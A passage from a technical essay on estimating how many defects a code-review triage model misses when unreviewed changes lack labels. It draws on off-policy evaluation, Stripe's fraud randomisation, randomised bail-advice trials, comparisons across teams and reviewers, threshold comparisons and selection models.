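Bottou and colleagues handle extreme weights by clipping, which here means setting any weight above a limit to zero. They got consistent results with a limit equal to the fifth-largest weight in the data. Clipping makes the estimate steadier but leaves out some outcomes, so they also calculate a bound on how much it could have left out.

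Another remedy is the self-normalised estimator, which survey statisticians call the Hájek estimator and which Swaminathan and Joachims (2015), in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, brought to learning from logged decisions. It divides by the total weight of the reviewed changes instead of by their expected weight:

estimated defect rate = (sum of R × Y / e(X)) / (sum of R / e(X))

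Suppose the random draw picks 430 changes instead of 400, and reviewers find defects in six. The plain estimator gives 120 defective changes and 8,480 sound ones, a total of 8,600, although the group has only 8,000. The self-normalised estimator gives a rate of 6/430, which implies about 112 defective changes and 7,888 sound ones. It needs the same routing probabilities as the plain estimator and has a slight bias that disappears as the data grow.

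Jeunen (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proves that another adjustment does at least as well as self-normalisation in large samples. The analyst chooses the constant baseline that minimises the variance of the estimate, subtracts it from every outcome before weighting, and adds it back at the end. This doesn't improve the estimate for the 8,000 changes. They all have the same routing probability, so the best baseline is their average defect rate, and with that baseline the two methods are equivalent in large samples. The baseline can help when routing probabilities vary.

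The doubly robust estimator adds a model of the outcome. Let m(X) be the model's predicted defect rate for a change. Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, start from the prediction and use the reviewed cases to correct it. For the number of defects, this becomes

estimated number of defects = sum over all changes of [m(X) + R × (Y − m(X)) / e(X)]

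The estimate is unbiased if either the routing probabilities or the model is accurate. When the probabilities are accurate, the correction removes the model's errors on average, however bad the model is. When the model is accurate, its errors already average zero, so wrong weights add no bias.

A model trained on the pooled labels, for example, predicts a 0.2% defect rate outside payments, or 16 defects in 8,000 changes. Its predictions for the 400 random reviews add up to 0.8 defects, but reviewers find six. Multiplying the difference of 5.2 by 20 adds 104 defects to the original 16, which gives 120 again. Correcting the predicted rate to the true 1.6% would reduce the variance by less than 2%, because the model still couldn't distinguish the changes with defects from the rest. A model that could narrow most of the defects down to a small group of changes would improve the precision more.

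### How the estimate can fail

Without the random reviews, e(X) is 0 for everything outside payments, so there are no findings there to weight. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies* (2026) explains that weighting can't evaluate an action that had no chance of being taken. A program that skips the unread changes might report 80 findable defects across all 10,000 changes, when there are 208. From the strict triage log, the team can still tell what would happen if it reviewed only some of its payments changes, because the log has findings for all of them, but it can't tell what it would gain by reviewing anything else.

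Random reviews also don't help much if they rarely cover the changes that the new policy would select. Li (2026), in *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?*, tested estimators for policies that pick a fixed number of the highest-scoring cases, as a team with 2,000 reviews a month does. The reliability of the estimates depended on how often the old policy had taken the actions that the new one would take, and making the old policy more random did not guarantee that it took those actions more often. For example, a team could review thousands of documentation changes at random and learn almost nothing about a policy that flags configuration files.

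The routing probabilities can also be wrong. Suppose someone raises the random review rate from 5% to 10% halfway through the month and nobody records it. Reviewers then read about 600 changes outside payments and find 9.6 defects on average. An analyst who still gives each change a weight of 20 would estimate 192 defects instead of 128. The self-normalised estimate would still be correct, because the wrong weight inflates both its numerator and denominator, but it would be wrong if the review rate had risen only for riskier kinds of change. The doubly robust estimate would be correct if its model predicted a defect rate of 1.6%, but would be 184 if the model predicted 0.2%.

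Analysts often try to reconstruct missing probabilities from the data. In Li's tests, which used simulated logs, the inverse-probability estimate failed in 6.3% of settings when it used the exact probabilities and in 37% to 63% when it used estimated ones. Doubly robust estimates hardly changed. Bad probabilities also spoiled a common warning sign, the effective sample size:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

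In the running example, 2,000 reviews have a weight of 1 and 400 have a weight of 20, so the 2,400 reviews carry about as much information about the overall defect rate as 617 equally weighted ones. A low figure normally means the estimate is unreliable, but Li found that when the model of the probabilities was poor enough, the worst estimates tended to have the highest figures.

Some systems have no clear probabilities to record. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) describe advertising at Meta, where several ranking models, an auction, filters and business rules together decide which advertisement a user sees. They therefore use the direct method, which relies on the outcome model's predictions alone, and train the model with extra weight on logged cases that resemble the new policies' choices. This improved their choice of policy in simulations and on production traffic.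 They recommend a live test if too many of a policy's choices fall outside the logged data, where the model can only extrapolate.

Review pipelines such as RADAR have many stages, which can make it hard to calculate the probability that a change gets reviewed. A team can avoid this difficulty by making the random draw last. After every automated stage has cleared a change to merge without review, the pipeline sends it to a reviewer with a fixed probability. The team then knows the probability of review for each of these changes, however complicated the earlier stages were.

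People who override the route cause a similar error. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of MSN, a news site whose editors sometimes lock a story in place. A typical log then records the editors' choice with the probability of the algorithm's choice. In code review, an uneasy author may ask for a review that the draw didn't assign. In the first section's variation, authors did this for half of the defective changes outside payments and 5% of the sound ones. Between these requests and the 5% random draw, reviewers would read 84 defective changes and find about 67 defects. An analyst who gave every reviewed change a weight of 20 would estimate more than 1,300 defects.

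The team can fix this by recording the draw separately and giving weight only to the changes it picked, whether or not their authors also asked for a review. It is harder to correct for cases where a busy reviewer approves a change that the draw picked without reviewing it. The team can count such changes as having no defect found, but the result is then an estimate of what reviewers would catch if they kept skipping reviews in the same way.

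The estimate can also be too optimistic if the team uses the same log to design and evaluate a policy, because the policy will partly fit chance patterns in the data. In eight of Li's settings with known answers, fitting policies on one part of the data and evaluating them on another reduced this bias by 58% to 92%.

### What to record

Agarwal and colleagues log the context, the action and its probability when each decision is made, then add the outcome later. For review triage, a log entry should contain the following.

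| What to record | Why |
|---|---|
| An identifier for the change, and the time of the decision | To match later findings to the right change |
| The features as they stood at that time | To work out what another policy would have done |
| The model version, risk score and threshold | To reproduce the decision |
| The route the model chose before any random draw | To measure the current policy |
| The routing probability | To calculate the weight |
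| The result of the random draw | To separate random reviews from requested ones |
| Whether a review took place, and any override | To find departures from the assigned route |
| What the reviewer found, and any later revert or incident, with dates | To supply the outcome |

The entry should hold the feature values rather than a link to a database that other programs update. For instance, one version of Meta's Diff Risk Score uses the number of earlier incidents in the same file as a predictor. If an analyst looked up that number months later, it might include an incident that the change itself had caused, and a new model tested on that data would appear to have predicted it.

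Outcomes also arrive at different speeds. Agarwal and colleagues wait the same length of time for each case's outcome, because otherwise the actions with the quickest results would have an unfair advantage. They derive each random draw from the case's identifier so that engineers can reproduce it.

### Letting suspect payments through

The payments company Stripe has used this method to detect card fraud. In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a talk published in 2018, Manapat describes a model that scores each payment and blocks those scoring above 50. Stripe learns that a payment was fraudulent when the cardholder disputes it, and cardholders can't dispute a payment that was blocked. A second model, trained a year later with the same features and method, performed much worse. Manapat attributes this mainly to the first model, which had been blocking the payments that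 the second needed to learn from.

Stripe's basic solution was to let through a random 5% of the payments it would have blocked. Manapat illustrates the calculation with invented numbers. Of a million payments, 900,000 score below 50, and 10,000 of those are fraudulent. The other 100,000 score above 50, and Stripe lets 5,000 of them through, of which 4,000 are fraudulent. Each of the 4,000 represents 20 fraudulent payments, so the model catches an estimated 80,000 of 90,000 frauds, a recall of 89%.

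Stripe then varied the probability with the score. Payments scoring just above 50, where the model's predictions were least certain, got through fairly often, while those scoring 100 might get through once in 10,000. For each payment, Stripe logged the score, the probability, the action the model would have taken and the action the system took. It could then use the same data to work out what would happen if it set the blocking threshold at 40 or 62 instead.

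Small probabilities also caused problems for the variable scheme. Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90-day window. A payment allowed through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so both measures changed sharply whenever such a payment entered or left the window.

Manapat also warns that the cases must be independent. A fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row, so Stripe would do better to draw once per checkout session than once per attempt. Programmers similarly often split a piece of work into several dependent changes or resubmit a change after revising it, so a team could make a single draw for each group of related changes.

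For Stripe, each random exception risked a fraudulent payment, and Manapat compares the total to a monthly budget for deliberate losses. A review team takes less risk, because its missing labels belong to changes that it would otherwise have merged unread. Collecting them takes reviewers' time but doesn't let any extra defects through, unless reviewers spend less time on riskier changes as a result. *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation* (2026) notes that if a team doesn't know which policies it will want to evaluate, every possible action needs a nonzero probability of being chosen.

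### Randomising what a judge sees

Releasing defendants or refusing treatment at random would be unacceptable. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2025), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, propose randomising the advice instead. A human makes every decision but sees the algorithm's recommendation only in randomly chosen cases.

They tested the design in Dane County, Wisconsin, where a judge decides at a first hearing whether to release an arrested person without payment or require cash bail. An algorithm called the Public Safety Assessment uses nine factors about the person's age and criminal history to score the risk that they will miss a court date or commit a new offence. A formula then turns the scores into a recommendation. The judge received the recommendation in a random half of cases.

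The labels are still selective, so each group has an unknown number of false positives, meaning people who had to post bail but would not have offended. Random assignment nevertheless reveals the difference between the groups. Everyone who would not offend if released falls into one of two categories:

P(would not offend) = P(cash bail, would not offend) + P(released, did not offend)

The left side is the same in both groups, apart from chance, because cases were assigned at random. The last term is observable. If it is two percentage points higher in the group where the judge saw the recommendation, the rate of unnecessary bail must be two points lower there. The other kind of error, releasing someone who then offends, can be observed in both groups. The researchers can therefore measure whether the recommendation reduced errors without knowing the total number of errors in either group.

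Unlike inverse weighting of the judge's decisions, this method doesn't require labels to be missing at random, so the judge can react to a defendant's manner or anything else outside the record. The main condition is that the recommendation affects what defendants do only through the judge's decision. This would fail if, for example, the judge told defendants about the recommendation and that changed their behavior.

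The data cover 1,891 first arrests, 25% of which were followed by new criminal activity. The judge departed from the algorithm's recommendation in just over 30% of cases, and agreed with it 5.6 percentage points more often when shown it. But the recommendations did not significantly change the overall error rate or the rate of either type of error. These are interim data from about 40% of the trial's cases, and Ben-Michael and colleagues present the results as an illustration of the method. A wider review, *Man and Machine* (2026), concludes that such tools have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

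The trial never let the algorithm decide alone, so the data give only a range for how well it would have performed without a judge. The uncertainty comes from people whom the algorithm would have released but the judge did not. D'Amour shows that, with a single group of human decisions and both kinds of error counted equally, the range of possible differences in error rate is twice the share of these cases. If these cases made up 10% of the total, the range would be 20 percentage points wide. Using both groups together can narrow the range.

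In Dane County, the algorithm was usually harsher than the judge when the two disagreed. Many of the disagreements therefore involved people whom the judge had released and whose behaviour was on record. The bounds were narrow enough to show that the algorithm alone would have required unnecessary bail substantially more often than the judge did. The judge's decisions were preferable if one unnecessary bail order counted as at least 1.78 times as bad as one release followed by a new offence. Llama 3, a language model given the same information, was also harsher than the judge.

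A software team could use this design if engineers rather than the model decided which changes to review. The team would show them the risk score for a random half of changes. Code review reverses which outcomes are known, because findings exist only for the changes that engineers sent to a reviewer. If reviewers found 55 defects in the half with scores and 40 in the half without, the scores would have led reviewers to find about 15 defects that would otherwise have merged unread, though the team still wouldn't know how many had merged in either half. With counts this small, a gap of 15 could easily be chance. The reviewers shouldn't know which changes came with a score, since they might read those more carefully. As in court, the trial would only bound how well the model would perform if it replaced the engineers' judgment entirely.

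## Using differences between reviewers and teams

Most old review records contain no changes picked for review at random, but they do contain decisions by many people, some of whom sent far more changes to review than others. If two teams handle similar changes and one team reads three times as many, its records include findings for the sort of change that the other team merged unread. Researchers developed ways to use such differences with court data, where judges with similar caseloads release very different shares of defendants.

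### Contraction

*The Selective Labels Problem* proposed a method called contraction for comparing a model with judges. It starts from the most lenient judge, whose records have outcomes for the largest share of defendants. Suppose this judge saw 1,000 people and released 900, of whom 180 failed to return to court. An analyst wants to know how many would have failed to return if the court had used the model to lower the release rate to 70%.

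The judge jailed 100 of the 1,000 defendants, and a 70% release rate means jailing 300. The analyst therefore sorts the 900 released defendants by the model's risk score and removes the 200 riskiest, as if the court had jailed them too. In general, if the judge released M of N defendants and the target release rate is r, the analyst removes M − rN. The analyst then counts the failures among the remaining 700. If there are 90, the failure rate is 90 out of 1,000, or 9%. A stricter judge who released 70% of a similar caseload and had 120 failures per 1,000 defendants did worse than the model would have done.

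The judge released everyone still on the list, so the analyst knows all their outcomes. But contraction can only make a lenient judge's decisions stricter, by striking people off. The analyst has no outcomes for the 100 people the judge jailed, so contraction can't evaluate release rates above 90%.

Contraction evaluates the model's ranking applied on top of the lenient judge's decisions, not the model on its own. Those 100 people stay in jail even if the model would have released some of them. The result is a good guide to the model alone only if the model and the judge rank mostly the same people as most dangerous.

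*The Selective Labels Problem* tests contraction on real data from health care, insurance and criminal justice, and reports that it was useful for comparing models with human decision-makers.

### Bail decisions in New York

Kleinberg and colleagues used the nearly random assignment of cases to judges as one of several ways to handle missing outcomes in New York City's bail records. In the version of their study published in 2018, one simulated policy reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduced jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Every category of crime fell, including violent crime, and the policy could also reduce racial disparities. These results are simulated, since no judge followed the algorithm.

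A judge who does worse than a model on one measure may have had other aims. Kleinberg and colleagues note that judges may care specifically about violent crime or racial inequity. UChicago Crime Lab (2024) re-examined the New York data with a method that allows for such aims and for information missing from the records. It tests whether a judge's choices are consistent with accurate predictions and some stable set of aims. The economist Ashesh Rambachan, who developed the method, applied it to 758,027 New York decisions. According to Courthouse News' *Can algorithms help judges make decisions*, he found that at least 32% of the judges made decisions inconsistent with maximising expected utility. The other judges may also have made mistakes, but the test could not rule out that their decisions reflected accurate predictions and stable aims.

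People review code for reasons besides finding defects, such as teaching a new colleague or keeping a design consistent. So even if a model would have found more defects with the same number of reviews, the team's reviewers aren't necessarily bad at spotting risky changes.

### Two teams with different review rates

In code review, labels come from reading a change, so the team that reviews most corresponds to the most lenient judge. Suppose the 10,000 changes in the running example come from two teams of equal size, neither of which uses triage yet. Team A reviews 60% of its changes and team B reviews 20%. Both are more likely to review payments changes, but within each kind of change, their choices are unrelated to whether a change is defective. Reviewers on both teams find 80% of the defects in the changes they read.

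| Team and kind of change | Changes | Reviewed | Defects found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team A, payments | 1,000 | 1,000 | 40 |
| Team A, everything else | 4,000 | 2,000 | 32 |
| Team B, payments | 1,000 | 500 | 20 |
| Team B, everything else | 4,000 | 500 | 8 |

Team B finds 28 defects a month with its 1,000 reviews and wants to know whether it would find more by using the triage model to choose which changes to review. It can't tell directly from its own records, because it left half of its payments changes unreviewed. Contraction uses team A's records instead. An analyst sorts team A's 3,000 reviewed changes by the model's score and drops the 2,000 with the lowest predicted risk, which leaves 1,000, or 20% of all team A's changes. The model ranks payments changes highest, so the remaining 1,000 are all payments changes, and team A found 40 defects in them. If team B's changes are like team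 A's, using the model would raise team B's monthly total from 28 defects to 40.

In both the bail and review procedures, the analyst starts with the decision-maker who has the most labels and discards labels until the rate matches that of the policy under test. The analyst discards the riskiest cases in the bail procedure and the safest in the review procedure.

The same limits apply. Team A's records can't show what a team would find by reviewing 80% of its changes, and they can't be used to fairly evaluate a model that would pick changes team A skipped. If team A never reads configuration files and a new model gives them its highest scores, contraction leaves those files out of the calculation, whether or not the model is right about them. The method compares numbers of findings, so it doesn't measure recall, which also depends on the defects in the 2,000 changes that team A left unread.

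### The team as an instrument

Contraction evaluates the model using only one team's records. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) uses the differences between decision-makers to estimate the missing outcomes. It treats the decision-maker's identity as an instrumental variable, or instrument. An instrument affects the decision but is otherwise unconnected to the outcome. In code review, the decision is whether to read a change, and the instrument, Z, is the team that handles it.

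An instrument has to meet three conditions. First, the teams must differ in how often they review changes with the same recorded features. Second, among such changes, the team that handles a change must be unrelated to whether it is defective and to any unobservables. Finally, the team may affect the recorded label only through the decision to review. When an extra assumption also holds, the defect rate is

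P(Y = 1 | X = x) = Cov(RY, Z | X = x) / Cov(R, Z | X = x)

Cov is the covariance, a measure of how much two quantities vary together. With two teams, the formula reduces to the difference between the teams in the share of changes where reviewers found a defect, divided by the difference in the share of changes they reviewed.

The formula is useful when unrecorded hunches influence which changes reviewers read. Suppose each team's 4,000 changes outside payments include 400 that make their authors uneasy. Of those 400, 11% are defective, compared with 1% of the other 3,600, so the overall rate is still 2%. Team B reviews half of the worrying changes and about 8% of the rest. Team A reviews 87.5% of the worrying changes and about 46% of the rest. As before, Team B reads 500 changes and Team A reads 2,000, but now they find 20 and 44 defects, respectively.

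Each team's own defect rate overstates the 1.6% that reviewers would find if they read every change. Team A finds defects in 2.2% of the changes it reads, and team B in 4.0%. The instrument gives the correct rate. Team A finds defects in 1.1% of all its changes outside payments and team B in 0.5%, a gap of 0.6 percentage points. Team A's review rate is 50% and team B's is 12.5%, a gap of 37.5 points. Dividing 0.6 by 37.5 gives 1.6%.

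This works because team A is 37.5 percentage points more likely than team B to review a change, whether or not the change makes its author uneasy. The extra changes that team A reviews are therefore a fair sample of all changes outside payments. Chen and colleagues' extra assumption generalises this by requiring that differences in how decision-makers treat a case be uncorrelated with the unrecorded part of its risk. They prove that, given the other conditions, the formula is correct if and only if this assumption holds.

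They describe three situations that satisfy it. The records might contain everything that predicts the outcome. The unobservables that influence the decision might be independent of those that influence the outcome. Or every decision-maker might respond to the unobservables by adding the same amount to the chance of a label, as the two teams do here.

Teams could easily break the assumption. Suppose team A reads all 400 worrying changes and 1,600 others, while team B picks its 500 without considering whether they are worrying. Team A finds 48 defects and team B finds 8, and the formula gives 2.7% instead of 1.6%. Team A's extra reviews include a disproportionate number of worrying changes, so they no longer represent the rest. The two teams' review rates and findings would not reveal the problem, and a team that reviews more may well also pay more attention to warnings.

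### Bounds from several teams

Chen and colleagues consider the extra assumption too strong for many real settings. Without it, differences between decision-makers give only a range for the share of changes that have a defect reviewers would find. The lowest possible share for each team assumes that none of its unread changes has such a defect, and the highest assumes that all of them do. If the teams handle comparable changes, the true share must lie within every team's range.

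In the example where both teams respond to unease in the same way, team A found defects in 1.1% of its changes outside payments and left 50% unread, so its range is 1.1% to 51.1%. Team B's range is 0.5% to 88%. Team A's range lies inside team B's, so team B's records don't narrow it. They would do so only if team B had found defects in a larger share of its changes than team A did, or had read and cleared a larger share.

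An analyst can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how risky an unread change could be. For instance, engineers might be confident that no change outside payments has more than a 10% chance of containing a defect that a reviewer would find, whatever its author knows about it. The top of Team A's range then falls from 51.1% to 6.1%. Chen and colleagues' theory allows for such limits, but they didn't use any in their experiments.

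One of those experiments used 10,459 approved loan applications with known repayment outcomes. The researchers simulated ten loan officers, assigned applications to them at random and hid the outcomes of those the officers would have refused. The officers' decisions depended partly on an unrecorded variable related to repayment. Models that used the officers' identities predicted repayment more accurately than models trained only on the visible outcomes, and their advantage grew as the unrecorded variable became more important. Weighting the visible cases by their recorded features helped little, as theory predicts when unrecorded variables drive the selection.

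Models trained with the bounds generally beat models trained with the exact formula, even in simulations where the formula's extra assumption held. Chen and colleagues suggest this is because the formula divides one estimate by another, which makes it unstable. If two teams' review rates differ by only two percentage points, an error of 0.1 points in the gap between their findings changes the estimated defect rate by five points.

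The trained classifiers are less useful for triage than the estimated rates and ranges. They weight both kinds of error equally, so they label a change defective only if its estimated probability of being defective is above 50%. With true defect rates of 5% and 2%, an optimal classifier of this type would label every change in the running example clean and send none to a reviewer.

Even many teams can't provide overlap for a kind of change that none of them reviews. De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, give the example of New Hampshire, where people arrested for murder may be ineligible for release before trial, however lenient the judge. In code review, if every team merges documentation changes unread, the gap in review rates is zero and the formula would divide by zero. (De-Arteaga and colleagues propose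 using the experts' agreement itself as a label, which is a way of training a model and not of checking the experts.)

### How changes reach teams and reviewers

Contraction and the instrument both require reviewers or teams to receive similar mixes of work. Courts often come close to this by assigning cases to whichever judge is on duty. Software companies usually assign changes by ownership, so the payments team gets payments code and the documentation team gets documentation. A team may review more because its code is riskier, and differences between teams would then partly reflect differences in their code.

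This can make a model look better than it is. If 7% of team A's payments changes were defective instead of 5%, its 1,000 remaining reviews would contain 56 findings instead of 40. Team B would then expect the model to raise its findings from 28 to 56, when they would actually rise only to 40. Analysts can check whether the two teams' changes are similar in size, file type and author experience, but they can't check differences that nobody recorded.

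Some changes do reach many teams in nearly the same form. For example, an AI agent might remove an outdated function call throughout a codebase and send each edit to the team that owns the file. If some teams review these edits and others merge them without review, comparing the teams on these edits is fairer than comparing them on their ordinary work. The result would apply only to edits of that type, and the surrounding code could still make the same edit riskier in some places than in others.

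A single team may also contain a usable comparison. Some teams assign changes to reviewers by rotation, so each reviewer gets a similar mix. If one reviewer reads every line and another approves most changes within minutes, the assigned reviewer can serve as an instrument for whether anyone read the change properly. But many teams choose the reviewer who knows the code best, or let the author choose. An author who is unsure of a change might pick a careful colleague for safety or an easygoing one for speed, and either habit would give the reviewers different mixes of changes.

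Similar skill at finding defects matters less in bail decisions, because the court records whether a released defendant returned, whichever judge ordered the release. Chen and colleagues can therefore treat every observed label as correct and assume that the judge affects the label only through the decision. That assumption does not hold automatically in code review, because a reviewer can read a defective change and miss the defect.

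Suppose team A's reviewers hurry because they have three times as many changes to read, and find only 60% of defects while team B's still find 80%. With the review numbers in the table, contraction leaves 30 findings in team A's records instead of 40. The model then seems to offer team B almost no improvement on its 28 findings, although it would still raise the number to 40. The instrument also gives too low a defect rate outside payments. Its estimate is 1.1%, but by reading everything team A's reviewers would find 1.2% and team B's would find 1.6%. A company could measure the difference in skill by having reviewers from both teams read the same sample of changes without seeing each other's comments.

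Contraction also needs enough cases from the most thorough team. Even with 5,000 changes on each team, a gap as large as the one between 28 and 40 findings would appear by chance nearly one month in five if both ways of choosing reviews were equally good. Three months of data with the same proportions would make chance an unlikely explanation. But the most thorough teams may be small. If team A merged only 250 changes a month, contraction to a 20% review rate would leave 50 reviews, with about two findings in total. An analyst could pool several thorough teams, but would have to assume that their workloads are comparable.

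### Comparing changes near a threshold

A company that has automated triage may have no differences between reviewers to exploit, because a threshold decides which changes get read. The company can instead compare changes that score just above the threshold with those that score just below it. If the model's scores vary smoothly, the two groups should be almost identical, except that a human reads only the first. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design.

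Suppose a later version of the triage model gives each change its own predicted defect rate, and the team reviews everything above 3%. In one month, 500 changes score just over 3% and another 500 score just under. Reviewers find 12 defects in the first 500. If risk doesn't jump at the threshold, they would have found about 12 in the second 500 as well.

The team can also use the comparison to study incidents, which it can observe on both sides of the threshold. If 3% of the changes in each group are defective, 15 defects a month reach production from the unread group and three from the reviewed group. If one in ten of these defects leads to a traced incident, the team would see about 18 incidents a year just below the threshold and three or four just above it. The difference estimates how many incidents review prevents among changes of that risk. The only assumption this estimate needs about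 unobserved factors is that they, too, are evenly matched near the threshold.

Authors who know their scores can upset this balance. Meta's Diff Risk Score, for example, blocks some changes until their authors modify them to score lower. An author might make a change safer, or might only split it into smaller pieces until each one passes. Either way, the changes just below the threshold would include many that authors had pushed there, so that group would no longer resemble the changes just above. An unusually large number of changes just under the threshold is a warning sign. Another rule that takes effect at the same score, such as an extra automated test, would also spoil the comparison.

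The comparison provides little evidence about changes far from the threshold, because it relies on the two groups having nearly the same score. Reviews of changes scoring 3.1% are good evidence about changes scoring 2.9%. To apply them to changes scoring 0.2%, the team would have to assume that risk keeps falling with the score, which is what it needs to check. In the earlier example of a blind spot, changes outside payments kept a score of 1.6% as they became more dangerous. With a threshold of 3%, none of them would be close enough to enter the comparison, so its result would be the same whether their true defect rate was 2% or 8%.

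Organisations within Meta set their own risk thresholds for RADAR, so changes between the 25th and 50th percentiles of risk might go to reviewers in one organisation and merge unread in another. If the two organisations write similar code, the stricter one's findings are evidence about the other's unread changes. A company that raises its threshold can also use what reviewers previously found in changes at the newly exempt risk levels, although those findings become outdated as the code changes. Neither comparison covers changes below the lowest threshold that any team has used, because reviewers have not read them.

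## Training a risk model when labels are missing

A team can use estimated defect rates to see how much its triage misses, but the triage model has to score each change separately. Training the model only on reviewed changes can make it misjudge the kinds of changes that are rarely reviewed. The alternatives all use something beyond the review records, such as the probability that each change was routed to review, a mathematical assumption or outside information.

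The table shows six methods applied to one month of the running example, in which the true defect rate among the 8,000 unread changes is 2.0%.

| Method | What the team does | What must be true | Defect rate it gives the 8,000 unread changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighting | Counts each reviewed change 1/e(X) times | Labels are missing at random and every kind of change has some chance of review | None, because e(X) is 0 |
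| Imputation | Predicts the missing labels from the reviewed changes | Features predict defects in the same way in read and unread code | 4.0%, if undetermined effects are set to zero |
| Selection model | Models the choice to review and the defect together | The assumed equations and distributions are right | None without further assumptions |
| Expert consistency | Labels changes clean if people almost always pass them | People agree because they are right | 0% |
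| Known total | Makes the predictions add up to a known number of defects | The total is right | 2.0% |
| Worst-case training | Assumes the worst about unread changes, within limits | The true rate is within the limits | 5.7%, with limits of 0% and 10% |

### Reweighting the reviewed changes

Ordinary training picks the parameters with the lowest average loss on the labelled changes. Reweighted training also uses the routing probabilities, and minimises

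sum over all changes of R × loss(Y, f(X)) / e(X)

where f(X) is the model's prediction. A change that had a 5% chance of review counts 20 times, as in the estimates of defect totals. If labels are missing at random and e(X) is always above zero, this sum equals, on average, the loss the model would have if every change had a label.

The weights matter only when the model can't fit each kind of change separately. Suppose reviewers read all the payments changes and a random 400 of the others, and on average find defects in 80 of the payments changes and 6.4 of the others. A model that can score the two groups separately predicts 4.0% for payments changes and 1.6% for the others, with or without weights. A model that can't tell the groups apart must give every change the same score. That score is 3.6% without weights and 2.1% with them, and 2.1% is the share of all changes in which reviewers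 would find a defect. Most real models are somewhere in between, with many features but not enough flexibility to fit every combination.

Under strict triage, the method has nothing to weight. In their lending simulation, Valdrighi and colleagues tried a doubly robust method anyway, using the model's predicted probability in place of the missing routing probability. The method's predictions got steadily worse as the lender retrained, possibly because its assumptions don't hold when a threshold decides who gets a loan.

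Reweighting also fails if unobservables influenced who or what got reviewed.

### Filling in the missing labels

Imputation replaces missing labels with predictions. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) describes two versions for lending. Both first fit a model to the funded loans to estimate the chance of default from an applicant's features. One version keeps the known outcomes and uses predictions for everyone else. The other uses predictions for everyone, including borrowers whose outcomes are known. Both then train a final model on the completed data. In the running example, a payments change with a known defect would have a label of 1 in the first version and 0.04 in the second.

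Training one model on another's predictions can be useful because the outcome model can be more complex than the final one. Coston and colleagues filled in labels with random forests, which average many decision trees, and then trained simple linear models. They also used the completed data to estimate a model's accuracy over all applicants. They needed this estimate because they were looking for models that were about as accurate as an existing one but whose average predictions differed less between applicants from disadvantaged areas and those from other areas.

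The researchers tested the method on 7,414 loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, which had funded 44.9% of them. Because repayment outcomes for the other applicants were unknown, they simulated funding decisions and defaults for all applicants, then hid the outcomes of loans refused in the simulation. Models trained on the completed data ranked all applicants more accurately than models trained only on funded loans, and about as accurately as reweighted models. Testing only on funded loans overstated the performance of the reweighted models and those trained only on funded loans.

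The simulated funding decisions and defaults depended only on recorded features, so labels were missing at random by design. The test therefore can't show how well imputation works when loan officers notice things that aren't in the records.

Imputation also can't create evidence about unread code. If an outcome model fitted to payments reviews predicted a 4.0% defect rate for all code, the final model would learn that rate as if reviewers had observed it.

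### Modelling the decision to review

Selection models allow for unobservables. The best known is the Heckman model, which the economist James Heckman developed in the 1970s. It has one equation for the decision to review and another for the outcome:

reviewed if Xa + u > 0

outcome = Xb + z

Here a and b are coefficients, and u and z represent unrecorded influences. In code review, u might include an author's unease and z the hidden danger behind it. The model assumes that u and z follow a joint normal distribution with covariance c. If u has a variance of 1, then

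average outcome among reviewed changes with features x = xb + c × φ(xa) / Φ(xa)

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. The last term is the distortion from selection. It is largest for changes that were unlikely to be reviewed, since something unrecorded probably prompted those reviews. The analyst estimates c together with the coefficients, and then drops the last term to predict the outcome for all changes.

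Balachandar and colleagues point out that, without further constraints, the Heckman model is identified only by the assumed form of its equations, and only weakly. The model is even harder to fit when outcomes are yes-or-no.

The variation in which uneasy authors ask for reviews shows why. Reviewers read 472 of the 8,000 changes outside payments and find defects in 64, a review rate of 5.9% and a finding rate of 13.6%. These two rates cannot determine the three unknowns in a yes-or-no selection model, which are the chance of review, the chance of a findable defect and the correlation between u and z. By varying the correlation, an analyst could fit any overall rate of findable defects from just under 1% to about 95%.

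Analysts often add an instrument, such as the team that handles a change, to a selection model. If a strict threshold on recorded features decides which changes are reviewed, no unrecorded factor affects that choice, and the model can only extrapolate to unread code.

### Adding a known total

Outside knowledge can supply the missing number. Balachandar and colleagues built a broader selection model for medical tests, in which each patient's risk depends on recorded features and a factor that can't be observed. The chance of being tested rises with that risk but can also depend on things like screening policies or unequal access to care.

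Balachandar and colleagues add two constraints to their model. The prevalence constraint fixes the average disease rate in the whole population at a known value. The expertise constraint assumes that some features affect who gets tested only through their effect on risk. For example, doctors presumably don't test a tall patient for cancer more often than a short patient with the same risk. They prove that fixing one of the model's parameters at its true value does not, on average, increase the uncertainty about any other parameter. In 200 simulated datasets, each constraint generally made the estimates more precise and more accurate.

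They then applied the model to breast cancer in 54,746 British women aged 45 or under. Over ten years, 51% of the women had a mammogram, and doctors diagnosed cancer in 3% of those. National statistics suggested a rate of 2% for the whole group, which implies that the untested women had a rate of about 1%.

Among tested women, 6.0% of the fifth that the model rated riskiest had cancer, compared with 1.8% of the fifth it rated safest. Among untested women who attended a later follow-up, the figures were 4.1% and 1.6%. The model's ranking scored 0.63 in both groups (0.5 is chance), about as good as established models with similar inputs. The women who came to the follow-up may not be typical of all untested women, but their results are a rare check on predictions for people outside the labelled data.

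Without the prevalence constraint, the model's estimates of cancer risk rose with age and then fell, which contradicts medical evidence. Britain routinely invites women for screening from the age of 50, so younger women who have mammograms tend to be at unusually high risk. The unconstrained model underestimated how far their risk exceeded that of other women their age.

In the running example, suppose the team knows that a month's changes contain 260 defects. Reviewers found 80 in payments changes, and if the team also knows that they find 80% of defects, it can infer that those changes contained 100. Then

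defect rate in unread code = (260 − 100) / 8,000 = 2.0%

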